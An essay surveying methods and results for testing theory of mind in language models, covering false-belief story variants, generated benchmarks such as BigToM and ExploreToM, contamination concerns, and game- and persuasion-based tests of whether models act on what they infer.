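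Turning the label to the wall tests whether a model answered "chocolate" because Sam trusts labels. If so, it should switch to "popcorn" once the label is hidden. A model that always names the real contents would also get this right, so the next question hides the popcorn as well.

An agreeable model might also take a shortcut on the last question by answering yes about any story. The testers should therefore ask the same question about the story in which Sam fills the bag and writes the label herself, where the best answer is no.

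Suppose one model answers "chocolate", explains that Sam only glanced at the label, and scores ten out of ten on the follow-up questions. A second model answers "popcorn" because "the bag is full of popcorn". It names one relevant change without explaining it, answers "popcorn" to both questions about the wall, and gives no other reading, so it scores two. A fixed test would pass the second model and fail the first, although the first showed a much better grasp of what Sam could know.

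Two people grade each answer separately, without being told whether a model or a person wrote it. Style could reveal the author, so answers are limited to forty words, and the graders also guess whether each one came from a model or a person. If they guess well, the testers should report that the grading was not blind.

The testers should also report how much the graders agree beyond chance, which is usually measured with Cohen's kappa. If the graders agree on 85% of the answers and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75.

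*SanSi* (2026) suggests further checks, which it used on an AI grader. It paired 499 answers with the wrong questions, and the grader marked them all incorrect. When the grader marked 500 answers again under reworded instructions, 97.4% got the same label. The questions had known correct answers, so human graders of explanations will probably agree less often.

Finally, people get the same story, instructions and word limit as the model. A person can't forget an earlier question, so each one answers the first question and only one follow-up. With fifty people for each of the five follow-ups, this takes 250 people. Their scores show what standard is reasonable for the guide. If most people also miss a second reading of the story, a model shouldn't lose credit for missing it.

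## Are varied stories better evidence than a fixed list?

The protocol for the popcorn story examines one story in depth. It takes less work to give a model many versions of a story and see which ones it gets wrong. More stories help only if no single shortcut solves them all.

The case for varied stories comes partly from animal research. A chimpanzee might learn how to act around a rival with closed eyes without understanding what seeing is. In 2015 Marta Halina argued that the evidence that it understands seeing is better if it treats closed eyes, a turned head and an opaque barrier alike, because all three prevent the rival from seeing. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* recommends the same strategy for language models.

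### One story in sixteen versions

That study tested GPT-3 on twelve new stories about moved objects. In one of them, Sean puts his book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket. Then Anna comes in and moves the book to the basket. In the false-belief version, Sean is in the kitchen when she does this. In the true-belief version, he watches her and then goes to the kitchen. Because he leaves the room in both versions, his leaving doesn't show whether his belief is false.

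The versions also differ in which place the story mentions first, which place it mentions last, and how the final sentence begins. The model has to complete that sentence, which starts with either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". Four choices with two options each make 16 versions of each story, or 192 for all twelve stories. Every version names each place twice, so counting mentions doesn't help the model choose between them.

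Suppose a model always answers with the last place mentioned. The story can describe the move as "from the box to the basket" or as "to the basket from the box". The wording doesn't affect what Sean knows, but it changes the model's answer.

| Does Sean see the move? | Last place mentioned | Right answer | Rule: "the last place" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | basket | box | wrong |
| No | box | box | right |
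| Yes | basket | basket | right |
| Yes | box | basket | wrong |

The rule is right half the time, no better than guessing. Always naming the first place mentioned, the old place or the real place also scores 50%. But in a less careful set of stories, where every false-belief version ended on the box and every true-belief version on the basket, a model using the rule would get full marks.

GPT-3 scored 74.5%, so it can't have relied on any one of these rules alone. Which place the story mentioned last had no clear effect on its answers, but GPT-3 did lean towards the old place when the story mentioned that place first.

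The human score of 82.7% leaves out nearly half of the 1,156 people the researchers recruited online. Each person read one version and typed one word. The researchers excluded people mostly for failing to say where the object had been at the start and at the end. If they had excluded only those whose answer named neither place, the human score would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

The higher figure probably better reflects how careful readers perform, since three quarters of the wrong answers to the checks named neither place, which suggests that people weren't paying attention. GPT-3 passed both checks on only 86% of the items, but its score apparently includes the items where it failed a check.

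### What have open models shown?

OpenAI has since withdrawn that version of GPT-3, so nobody can repeat the test on it. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same 192 versions to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models had between 14 million and 32 billion parameters.

For 14 of the 41 models, the answers depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The average score was 56.4%, and the best was 74.5%, the same as GPT-3's. Scores rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. Seven additional models, most of them larger, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, all below the human score.

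Trott and colleagues asked how much of people's ability could come from exposure to language, which is all these models had to learn from. They conclude that language can explain some of it, but no model's probabilities fully accounted for how strongly people's answers depended on what the character had seen. They didn't test the most capable closed models, so the study doesn't show how much a larger system could learn from language alone.

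One quirk did appear equally in people and models. Both named the old place more often after "Sean thinks" than after "Sean goes to get". A likely reason is that speakers tend to say "knows" when they are sure something is true, so "thinks" suggests that Sean may be wrong. Kosinski had worried that "believes" gives the same hint.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) examines this quirk more closely in 17 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, using the same 192 versions. The word "thinks" made the models better at false-belief versions and worse at true-belief ones. The table gives the results at the end of the main training phase for four sizes of OLMo 2, a model whose developers also publish its training data. The last row averages the other four.

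| Version | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Average | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

The 13-billion-parameter model would have scored 94% on a fixed list of false-belief stories with questions about what the character thinks, but it scored 19% on the true-belief versions of the same stories. The average of 64% doesn't show either result. The best argument for balanced stories is that they show which kinds of question a model gets wrong, as well as how many.

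Average scores rise with model size, in line with the results of Trott and colleagues. But across the 17 models, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Part of the apparent progress may be a growing tendency to expect characters to be mistaken.

Training models to follow instructions reduced the effect of "thinks", while training them to reason increased it. This resembles the trade-off in o1-preview and o3-mini, which did well on false beliefs and badly on true ones. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning first.

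They argue that it is fair to credit a model with theory of mind only if its score doesn't depend on whether the belief is true or false. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, because adults also found the true-belief versions somewhat harder. A gap as small as the human one shouldn't count against a model, but a gap of 75 points should.

### Can a program write the stories?

Twelve stories are still few, however many versions each has. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduces a much larger test, BigToM, built from sentences that GPT-4 wrote and a program could combine in different ways. Each story follows a causal template, an outline of how a character's perceptions and desires lead to her beliefs and actions.

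In one story, a barista called Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The program adds a sentence in which Noor either sees the swap or doesn't, and changes nothing else. It can also state or omit her original belief, or replace the swap with something irrelevant, such as a musician starting to play. GPT-4 filled in 200 templates, and each produced 25 combinations of sentences, for a total of 5,000 test items.

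Some questions describe what Noor sees and ask what she believes or will do. Others describe what a character does, and the model has to work out what she believes. Gandhi and colleagues gave credit for a false-belief version only if the model also passed the matching true-belief version. The table shows how often GPT-4 passed both versions without being given an example.

| The model must infer | Original belief omitted | Original belief stated |
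|---|---|---|
| a belief, from what the character sees | 97% | 90% |
| an action, from what the character sees | 79% | 90% |
| a belief, from what the character does | 40% | 40% |

People found the last kind hardest too, scoring 82% on true beliefs and 72% on false ones. An action often leaves some doubt about what the character knows. In one story, an octopus opens an oyster, which turns out to have no pearl, and swims away. Mei, a pearl diver, then dives to collect the oyster. According to the answer key, she still believes it contains a pearl. That is the natural reading, but the story leaves out whether she saw the octopus.

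Having GPT-4 write a test that it then takes could bias the results. Gandhi and colleagues checked for this by having Claude 2 write a second test. GPT-4 scored about as well on this test as on its own, and better than Claude 2 did.

A more serious problem is that 5,000 items from one template are less varied than a reader might expect from the number. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences tend to have similar structures. This may be why the small models that Soubki and Rambow trained on part of BigToM got over 90% of the remaining questions right.

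### Searching for stories that a model fails

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories a particular model gets wrong. Characters can enter and leave rooms, move or alter objects, and talk in private or in front of others. They may also watch in secret, or miss something because they are distracted by a phone. After every action, the program updates its record of where things are and what each character knows, so it can work out the right answers without a language model.

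The program builds a story three actions at a time. After each addition, it asks the model questions about the story so far, then continues from the most promising drafts. To choose between drafts, it uses a standard search method called A*, which looks for the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the share of questions about draft s that the model answers correctly, and h(s) is a small penalty for drafts that are unlikely to meet the researchers' other requirements, such as the number of characters. A low total means the draft is both difficult and usable.

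The paper's abstract reports that the search lowered GPT-4o's score to 9% and Llama 3.1 70B's to 0%, but these are each model's worst results on eighteen sets of stories. Their best results were 77% and 75%, respectively. On a random sample of questions about stories chosen to be hard for them, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%. The questions seem to be sound, since a human check of 100 of them confirmed 99 of the program's answers.

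Even the middling scores come from stories that the program chose because the model did badly on them. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and its errors fall at random. If each story has four questions, the model will get three or more wrong on only about 3% of stories. But a search through 50 stories has roughly a 75% chance of finding at least one like that, and that story alone would make the model look much worse than it is.

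The results from Sclar and colleagues suggest that selection explains part of the difficulty, but not all of it. GPT-4o scored 68% on stories chosen to be hard for Llama and 74% on stories chosen to be hard for Mixtral, another open model. It scored lower on stories chosen to be hard for GPT-4o itself, as we would expect if the search partly picks out mistakes particular to one model. But it still got at least a quarter of the questions wrong on the stories chosen for the other models. A search like this is useful for finding what confuses a model, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model gets confused.

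### Do harder stories still test an understanding of minds?

An ExploreToM story can have up to fifteen actions, two rooms and four people. A model might fail because it has lost track of where an object is, which has little to do with understanding minds.

Sclar and colleagues' own results support this objection. They separated questions whose answer depends on the character asked about from questions with the same answer for every character. A model can answer the second kind just by following events.

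| Model | Answer depends on the character | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 31% |
| Mixtral | 45% | 26% |

The models did worse on the questions in the second column than on those in the first, which suggests that telling one mind from another isn't their main problem. Sclar and colleagues reply that nobody can keep track of beliefs without keeping track of facts, so this weakness matters for theory of mind too. That is true, but when a model fails because it lacks a prerequisite, we can't tell whether it could do the rest. Keeping track of facts is an auxiliary demand, like a child's need to remember both the basket and the box. Hu and colleagues warn that items designed to defeat a model may measure general reasoning.

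On the other hand, social life often requires people to keep track of who saw and heard what. If one of four friends at dinner steps outside while another announces a pregnancy, the others have to remember who was at the table. Anyone who forgets will misjudge who knows, however well they understand false beliefs. Long stories are therefore a fair test of whether a model can be relied on in such situations, but a poor test of whether it can attribute a false belief at all.

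Researchers can test whether a model struggles with keeping track of the facts or with reasoning about beliefs by also asking about the facts of every story. If the model does well on beliefs whenever it has the facts right, its problem is keeping track of the facts. If it still does badly, its problem is more likely to be with beliefs. Researchers can also lengthen a story with events that don't affect what anybody believes, changing one thing at a time as Pi and colleagues did with the transparent container.

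### How do newer models do on a wider range of tasks?

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and tests can cover more than moved objects. *CogToM* adapts 46 kinds of task, mostly from psychology, into 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. The tasks cover emotions, desires, intentions, perception, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal language. The study tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025.

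The Llama 2 models, from 2023, scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. On the kinds of task that earlier tests already included, average accuracy across all the models was 90% or more for most questions, so these tasks can no longer distinguish between good models.

The newer models' results are still uneven. GPT-5.1 got 96% on questions about people who hide their emotions, but only 62% on the See-Know task, which tests whether a model understands that somebody who hasn't seen something may not know about it. Children usually master this well before they understand hidden emotions. GPT-3.5 had similar trouble connecting seeing with knowing in Ullman's tests with transparent containers.

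On tasks about what another person can see from their position, median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. *CogToM* suggests that language models learn emotional and social understanding from text more easily than the basic perception that people take for granted.

These scores may understate what the models can do, because the instructions told them to give only a letter, without any reasoning. The scores may also favor GPT-5.1, which wrote most of the questions and proposed answers, even though human experts checked them. Several stronger models have come out since.

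A wide range of tasks also makes an overall score harder to interpret. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* points out that people's scores on different theory of mind tests are often only weakly related, so the tests may not measure a single ability. For GPT-5.1, the separate scores of 96% and 62% are more informative than an average above 80%.

### What happens once the stories are public?

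Keller and Eisenmann think GPT-4's training data probably included the older theory of mind tests. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem they call "training away". Developers of closed models keep updating them with new test items, so the models seem more sophisticated even though they work the same way as before.

A program that writes endless new stories may not solve this, because once it is public, anyone can use it to make training material. Sclar and colleagues did this themselves when they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 79,700 questions from ExploreToM. They then gave it other tests.

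| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Sclar and colleagues present these gains as an improvement in theory of mind. The model did learn something it could use beyond its training stories. But ToMi's stories involve only entering, leaving and moving objects, all of which ExploreToM also covers. The gain was much smaller on BigToM, and there was none on FANToM, which uses long conversations. Sclar and colleagues attribute the lack of gain on FANToM to length, since its texts can be more than three times as long as any in the training data.

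If a developer did the same without saying so, readers would see only the 95%. New stories from a public program guard against memorized answers, but a model can still be trained on stories of the same type. That isn't cheating, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how the model would do in other situations until somebody tests them.

One remedy is to test open models whose parameters are fixed. Nobody can train away a failure in a copy that others have already downloaded, and stories written after a model was finished can't have been in its training data. For older stories, researchers can search the training data if it is public. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the data for the OLMo models and K2-V2 and found web pages connected with the 192 versions, but not the stories themselves.

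This approach is also limited because few developers publish their training data, and searching that data for particular stories won't rule out similar ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the largest OLMo 2 model had learned the general form of a false-belief story. The strongest models are closed, so the cleanest evidence is about weaker ones.

The other remedy is to keep the stories secret, which works for closed models too. But then outsiders can't check whether the stories are clear or the answer key is right, and much of the argument over Ullman's stories was about that. Testing a closed model also usually requires sending the stories to its developer's computers, so they may not stay secret after the first use.

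Testers could write a new set of stories for each round and publish the old one afterwards. But the sets might differ in difficulty, which would make scores from different years hard to compare. Testing one fixed open model on every set would help, because a change in its score could only come from the stories.

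## Does using what others believe count for more than answering questions about it?

The model only answers questions about the stories, however varied they are. It never has to act on Sally's mistake, for example by telling her where the marble went. People mostly use what they know about others' beliefs to decide what to do. A model that answered every question correctly but didn't use the answers when deciding how to act would lack much of what makes theory of mind useful.

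### Predicting Rock without playing Paper

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to others. They argue that most tests for language models measure only the literal kind. Such tests are usually enough for people, because someone who can predict an opponent's next move will normally act on the prediction, but we can't assume that a language model will. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this problem a "knowing-doing gap", and *DialToM* (2026) tests for it with separate questions about what has happened in a dialogue and where the dialogue will go next.

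Riemer and colleagues' main example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move a hundred times in a row. If that move is Rock, the best reply is always Paper. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure a player's regret, the points it missed compared with perfect play:

regret = sum over all rounds of (points for the best reply − points earned)

A player who picks all three moves equally often scores 0 on average, a regret of 1 per round. The table compares three language models with a simple program that counts the opponent's moves and learns by trial and error which reply earns points.

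| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly, yet it played barely better than chance. Choosing evenly at random among the three moves is sensible against a stranger, because nobody can exploit it, but not against an opponent that has played Rock fifty times.

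The gap is clear, but it may not be between understanding someone and using that understanding. After a long run of "Rock", a language model can predict the next move just by continuing the pattern, which it was trained to do. When Riemer and colleagues instead asked Mixtral what the next move would be, its accuracy fell from 97% to 60%. When it had to reason step by step before answering, its accuracy fell to 34%, about the same as guessing.

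They also told a later model, Llama 3 70B, which move the opponent was about to make. Its regret was still 0.24 per round, three times that of the counting program. A player that loses points even when it knows the opponent's move has trouble working out the best reply. This is an auxiliary demand, since seeing that Paper beats Rock takes no theory of mind.

By contrast, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played almost perfectly but predicted poorly. So neither a low nor a high prediction score proves how well a model will act. Riemer and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to let a model act should test how it acts. That follows even if the gap has a mundane cause, because a bad decision can lose a user money whichever step went wrong. The researchers accept that literal theory of mind may be enough if a person only wants the model's insight and will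 make the decision alone.

### Does Mary pay for the moldy chips?

A model can also fail to use what it knows while it is still only answering questions. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, had language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged sound. In one of them, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks. Three questions follow:

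1. Is Mary likely to be aware that the can has moldy chips in it? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (Pay.)
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
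| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 was the newest of the 21 models that Gu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 on the last two questions. General improvements in models evidently aren't enough to close this gap.

GPT-4o seems to have answered as if Mary knew about the mold, since a score of 15% is too low to come from guessing. The model made the same mistake about a neighbor who sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Even when it reasoned step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep a safe distance and call animal control. Its reasoning started from the snake and never addressed how the neighbor could know about it.

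Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question helped much more than telling it to think step by step. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67% to 97% on predicting what the character will do, and from 25% to 84% on judging whether that behavior was reasonable. So it could use the fact that Mary doesn't know, but it seldom did so unprompted. The reminder is also a hint that Mary's knowledge matters. GPT-4o improved too, but only to 42% on judging whether the behavior was reasonable.

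The last question is somewhat ambiguous. Buying the moldy chips is reasonable given what Mary knows but not given the facts, and people use "reasonable" in both senses. The question about what Mary will do is less ambiguous, so the drop on that question is better evidence.

The high scores on the first question are also open to doubt, because every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of the important fact and the right answer is always "no". A model that tended to say that people don't know things would get full marks, as Llama 2 nearly did on the faux pas test. This tendency may also explain why the small models that Soubki and Rambow trained on SimpleToM scored at least 97%. True-belief controls, such as a version in which Mary opens the can first, would show how far the scores depend on working out what the character knows rather than on defaulting to "no".

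SimpleToM doesn't measure functional theory of mind as Riemer and colleagues define it, because the model takes no action and isn't affected by what Mary does. By their definition, predicting that she will pay is literal theory of mind. The results do show that a model can answer one question about a character's mind correctly and still get the next one wrong, even when the second answer follows from the first.

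### Picking the same word as a stranger

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) make the model a participant in the situation. In their game, EAST, two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words. They can't communicate, and they win if they pick the same word. Economists use the term "Schelling point" for a choice that people settle on in such cases because it stands out to everyone.

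In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what each player knows about the other, and both players learn exactly who knows what from the instructions.

| Who knows the other's profession? | Expected word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon has only one profession to go by, and the tailor knows it |
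| Neither player | bicycle | Neither can expect the other to think of tailoring or surgery |

Rocca and colleagues ran ten such scenarios in all three conditions. They ran each combination with three prompts, which told the model to answer straight away, to reason step by step, or to reason about what the other player knows. That makes 90 games for each of 14 models, or 1,260 in total.

Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the expected word in nearly every game in the first two conditions. When only one player knew the other's profession, most of the other models did so in just 20% to 30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. The better-informed player usually made the mistake. In one game, the model playing the tailor chose "fabric" because it assumed the surgeon knew it was a tailor, although the instructions had ruled this out.

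When neither player knew the other's profession, most models nearly always failed unless the prompt told them to think about the other player. With that instruction, they succeeded in only 10% to 30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without the instruction. Some models correctly described what both players knew but still chose different words, which is the gap Riemer and colleagues had in mind.

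Games shouldn't need an answer key, since the players either match or they don't. But Rocca and colleagues decided in advance which word was right in each condition, and they counted a match on any other word as "accidental". Two models that both pick "scalpel" when each knows the other's profession have won the game they were told to play, yet they get no credit in the main results. This rule is partly justified, since two copies of one model may match only because they share a quirk, but it brings back the problem of interpretive room.

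The condition in which neither player knows anything leaves the most room for other reasonable choices. For a carpenter and a pianist, the words are "sawdust", "crescendo", "hammer" and "water", and the expected choice is "water", but "hammer" is an everyday word too. A sensible player might also choose the first word on the list, which would fail only because the researchers shuffled the list separately for each player, without saying so in the instructions. Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested people on the game, so we don't know how often two people would choose "water".

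The winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also wrote the scenarios, so it is likely to agree with the researchers about which word fits both professions. It was the only full-size frontier model tested, and the open models had at most 31 billion parameters, so the results show more about the weakness of small models than about differences among the best ones. Each model played only ten games for each combination of condition and prompt, so one game changes a score by ten points.

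### How many steps ahead does a player think?

A player's moves in a repeated game can reveal how the player reasons about an opponent. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two such games to compare 2,099 language model runs with 251 people.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking otherwise. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player over 150 rounds. Sohail and colleagues checked which of three formulas best predicted each group's choices.

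With **reinforcement learning**, the player repeats whatever has paid off and ignores the employer altogether. With **fictitious play**, the player estimates the chance that the employer won't inspect, and updates it after each round:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (what the employer did − old estimate)

Here "what the employer did" is 1 for not inspecting and 0 for inspecting, and η sets how fast the player learns. If the old estimate is 0.5, η is 0.3 and the employer doesn't inspect, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

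With **influence play**, the player also considers what the employer has learned from watching. An employer who has just seen the employee work will expect more work and see less need to inspect, so the formula adds κ × (what the employee did − what the employer expected), where working counts as 1. If the employee worked, the employer had put the probability of that at 0.2, and κ is 0.1, the estimate rises by another 0.08 to 0.73. The player is now using a belief about the employer's belief. If κ is zero, the formula is the same as in fictitious play.

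Some of the models also played under a second prompt, which made them predict the employer's choice before making their own.

| Player | Average payoff | Best-fitting formula |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | influence play |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 27.8 | influence play |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | reinforcement learning |
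| DeepSeek, predicting first | 25.1 | fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | none of the three |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 22.4 | influence play |

GPT-5 matched people without any special prompt. Predicting first helped every model that tried it, but not always because the predictions were good. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance, and Gemini worse. Without the prompt, GPT-4.1 had worked in only 5% of rounds and DeepSeek in 1%, so they could gain a lot just by becoming less predictable. "Influence play" in the last column describes only the pattern in a player's choices, which Gemini fit even though it predicted its opponent worse than chance.

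The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs that looked zero, one or two steps ahead. A zero-step program doesn't predict its opponent's move. A one-step program treats its opponent as a zero-step player and plays the best reply, and a two-step program does the same for a one-step player. The best strategy is to look exactly one step further than the program, so a good player has to work out how many steps ahead the program looks.

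GPT-5 outscored people against all three programs. People did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better. GPT-5 tended to think one step ahead of every program, according to a fitted model that tracks a player's changing beliefs about its opponent, while people clearly did so only against the simplest one.

The comparison was not quite fair to people. The language models saw a list of the last ten rounds before every move, while people had to remember those rounds and choose within three seconds. GPT-5 could also reason at length before each move. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same list would have strengthened their claims.

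### Is it only learning the opponent's habits?

A player could win many of these games without attributing a belief to anyone. The program that always plays Rock has no beliefs to work out, and the best player against it was usually another program that counted moves. Riemer and colleagues define functional theory of mind by its results and say that it doesn't require a model of anyone's mind. By that definition, a program that counts moves has more of it than Llama 2, which is strange for an ability that is supposed to involve beliefs and desires.

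The opponents in Sohail and colleagues' games are harder to beat by counting, because they react to the player. Even so, without thinking about what the employer expects, a player could learn from the list of past rounds that the employer inspects less often after the player works. In rock-paper-scissors, players who more often thought the right number of steps ahead didn't reliably score higher. The correlations were weak, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If winning depended on reading the opponent's mind, we would expect a stronger link.

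People also learn their opponents' habits, and a chess player can legitimately use the fact that an opponent always castles early. GPT-5's results are still useful, but the objection means they are better evidence that the model adapts to opponents than that it understands them.

Researchers could check whether a player is reasoning about its opponent's expectations or repeating a learned pattern by changing what the opponent knows but not its past moves. Halfway through the inspection game, for instance, they could tell the player that the employer can no longer see whether anybody works. A player that had been reasoning about the employer's expectations should change its strategy at once, whereas one that had only learned a pattern would carry on until the pattern broke.

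Another way is to use tasks in which there are no habits to learn, because the model meets each partner only once.

### Persuading someone whose mind you can't see

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed such a task, in which a persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals and can do so only by revealing facts about them. The target initially prefers proposal C, and the persuader wants A. If the target learns two particular facts, it will switch to A. If it learns everything, it will choose B, so a persuader who reveals every fact will lose.

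Which two facts will persuade the target depends on what it already knows and cares about. The persuader can see this information in one version of the task and has to ask for it in the other. People beat o1-preview by 11% when they had to ask, but o1-preview did better when it could see the information.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3, a stronger reasoning model. The target was a program that answers questions truthfully, never volunteers information and can't be charmed. When o3 could see the target's knowledge and values, it succeeded in 65% of games, compared with 22% for people. When it had to ask about them, it succeeded in 6%, compared with 29% for people and roughly 10% for a strategy of revealing facts at random.

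In the games where they had to ask, people asked about the target's mind 6.1 times on average and revealed 2.5 facts. The model asked 4.7 times and revealed 5.3 facts, although two well-chosen facts would have been enough. It could evidently use information about another mind very well, but it didn't collect enough before it started revealing facts. No false-belief story could have uncovered this weakness, because the story always supplies the information.

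Moore and colleagues concede that the cause might be poor planning over several steps, or that o3 expected a more cooperative partner. What happened with human targets fits the second explanation to some extent. When people played the target, with values that the researchers had assigned to them, o3 succeeded in 51% of the games in which it had to ask, and human persuaders in 34%. People may let slip what they want without being asked, and they respond to rhetoric. So the more realistic version is a better guide to how much influence o3 could have, but a worse test of theory of mind. (It is also a small sample, because the researchers kept only 184 of 413 games. They dropped most of the others because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values.)

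### The same problem as a question and as a task

None of these studies tests a model on the same problem in both forms, so a gap between answering and acting could arise because one task is harder. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It adapts the stories of ExploreToM so that the model has to make a character hold a given belief by moving people and objects, rather than read a story and say what the character believes.

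Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. The model can send both of them to the break room, then send Liam out, and then Ava. In effect, the model creates its own Sally-Anne story. For every goal, the researchers also generated a story in which the goal comes true and asked the model questions about that story. The table covers the 440 goals that involve a false belief. To pass, a model had to answer every question about the story correctly or, when given the goal instead, achieve every part of it.

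| Model | Passed by answering | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

These four models answer questions about equally well, with Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly ahead, but GPT-5's actions succeed more than twice as often as Gemini's. Both columns involve the same beliefs, so I think this is the best evidence that a test of answers can miss something important.

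GPT-5's success at answering questions about beliefs only weakly predicted its success at using them. It achieved 82% of goals when it answered the related questions correctly and 73% when it answered them incorrectly. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to work as agents may have made them better at tasks that call for action. Acting may also be easier because the model can choose the simplest way to bring about a belief, whereas to answer questions it has to follow whatever story it is given.

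Forty people did the same tasks by dragging figures around a screen. GPT-5 was the only model to beat them, but its success varied more with the setting. Across five settings, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception, its pass rate on false-belief tasks had a standard deviation of about four percentage points, compared with two for people. The tasks were the same in every setting, so the setting shouldn't matter to someone reasoning only about who saw what.

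A model can't succeed at this test by learning an opponent's habits, because there is no opponent, but Slater and colleagues don't rule out other shortcuts. A model could do much of the task by assuming that people believe whatever they last saw, and the characters always go where the model sends them. A model might also fail to act because it plans poorly. But planning can't be the whole difficulty, because both people and models did better on the parts of a goal about where things really were than on the parts about what somebody believed.

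## Does it matter how the model reaches its answer?

GPT-5 can get Liam to believe that Ava is in the break room, but we can't tell from its success whether it reasoned about Liam or applied a rule about who was last in which room. Whether the difference matters depends on what "theory of mind" means. Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about language models comes from people using the phrase in two ways.

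### The same answers or the same method?

By one definition, a model has theory of mind if it attributes the same mental states as people do when reading the same story. A stricter definition also requires it to reach those answers by the same kind of computation as people. A machine that looks up products in a stored multiplication table can multiply by the first definition but not the second. Similarly, a robot programmed to react to a red dot behaves as a child does in front of a mirror, but for a different reason.

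Both sides can be right, because most studies that credit models with theory of mind compare the models' answers with people's, while most studies that deny it use altered stories to argue that the models don't work the way people do.

Hu and colleagues prefer to ask how a model computes its answers, partly because people use theory of mind in too many situations to test them all. Similarly, nobody could check a calculator by trying every possible product, but someone who knows which procedure it follows can predict its answers to untried products.

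Psychologists don't agree on the procedure people use to infer what others think and want. People may have a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and work backwards from what they see someone do. They may imagine what they would do in that person's place, or go straight from visible cues to a mental state. People also recall some answers from memory, as most adults do with 7 × 8. Until psychologists settle this, nobody can say exactly which procedure a model would have to match.

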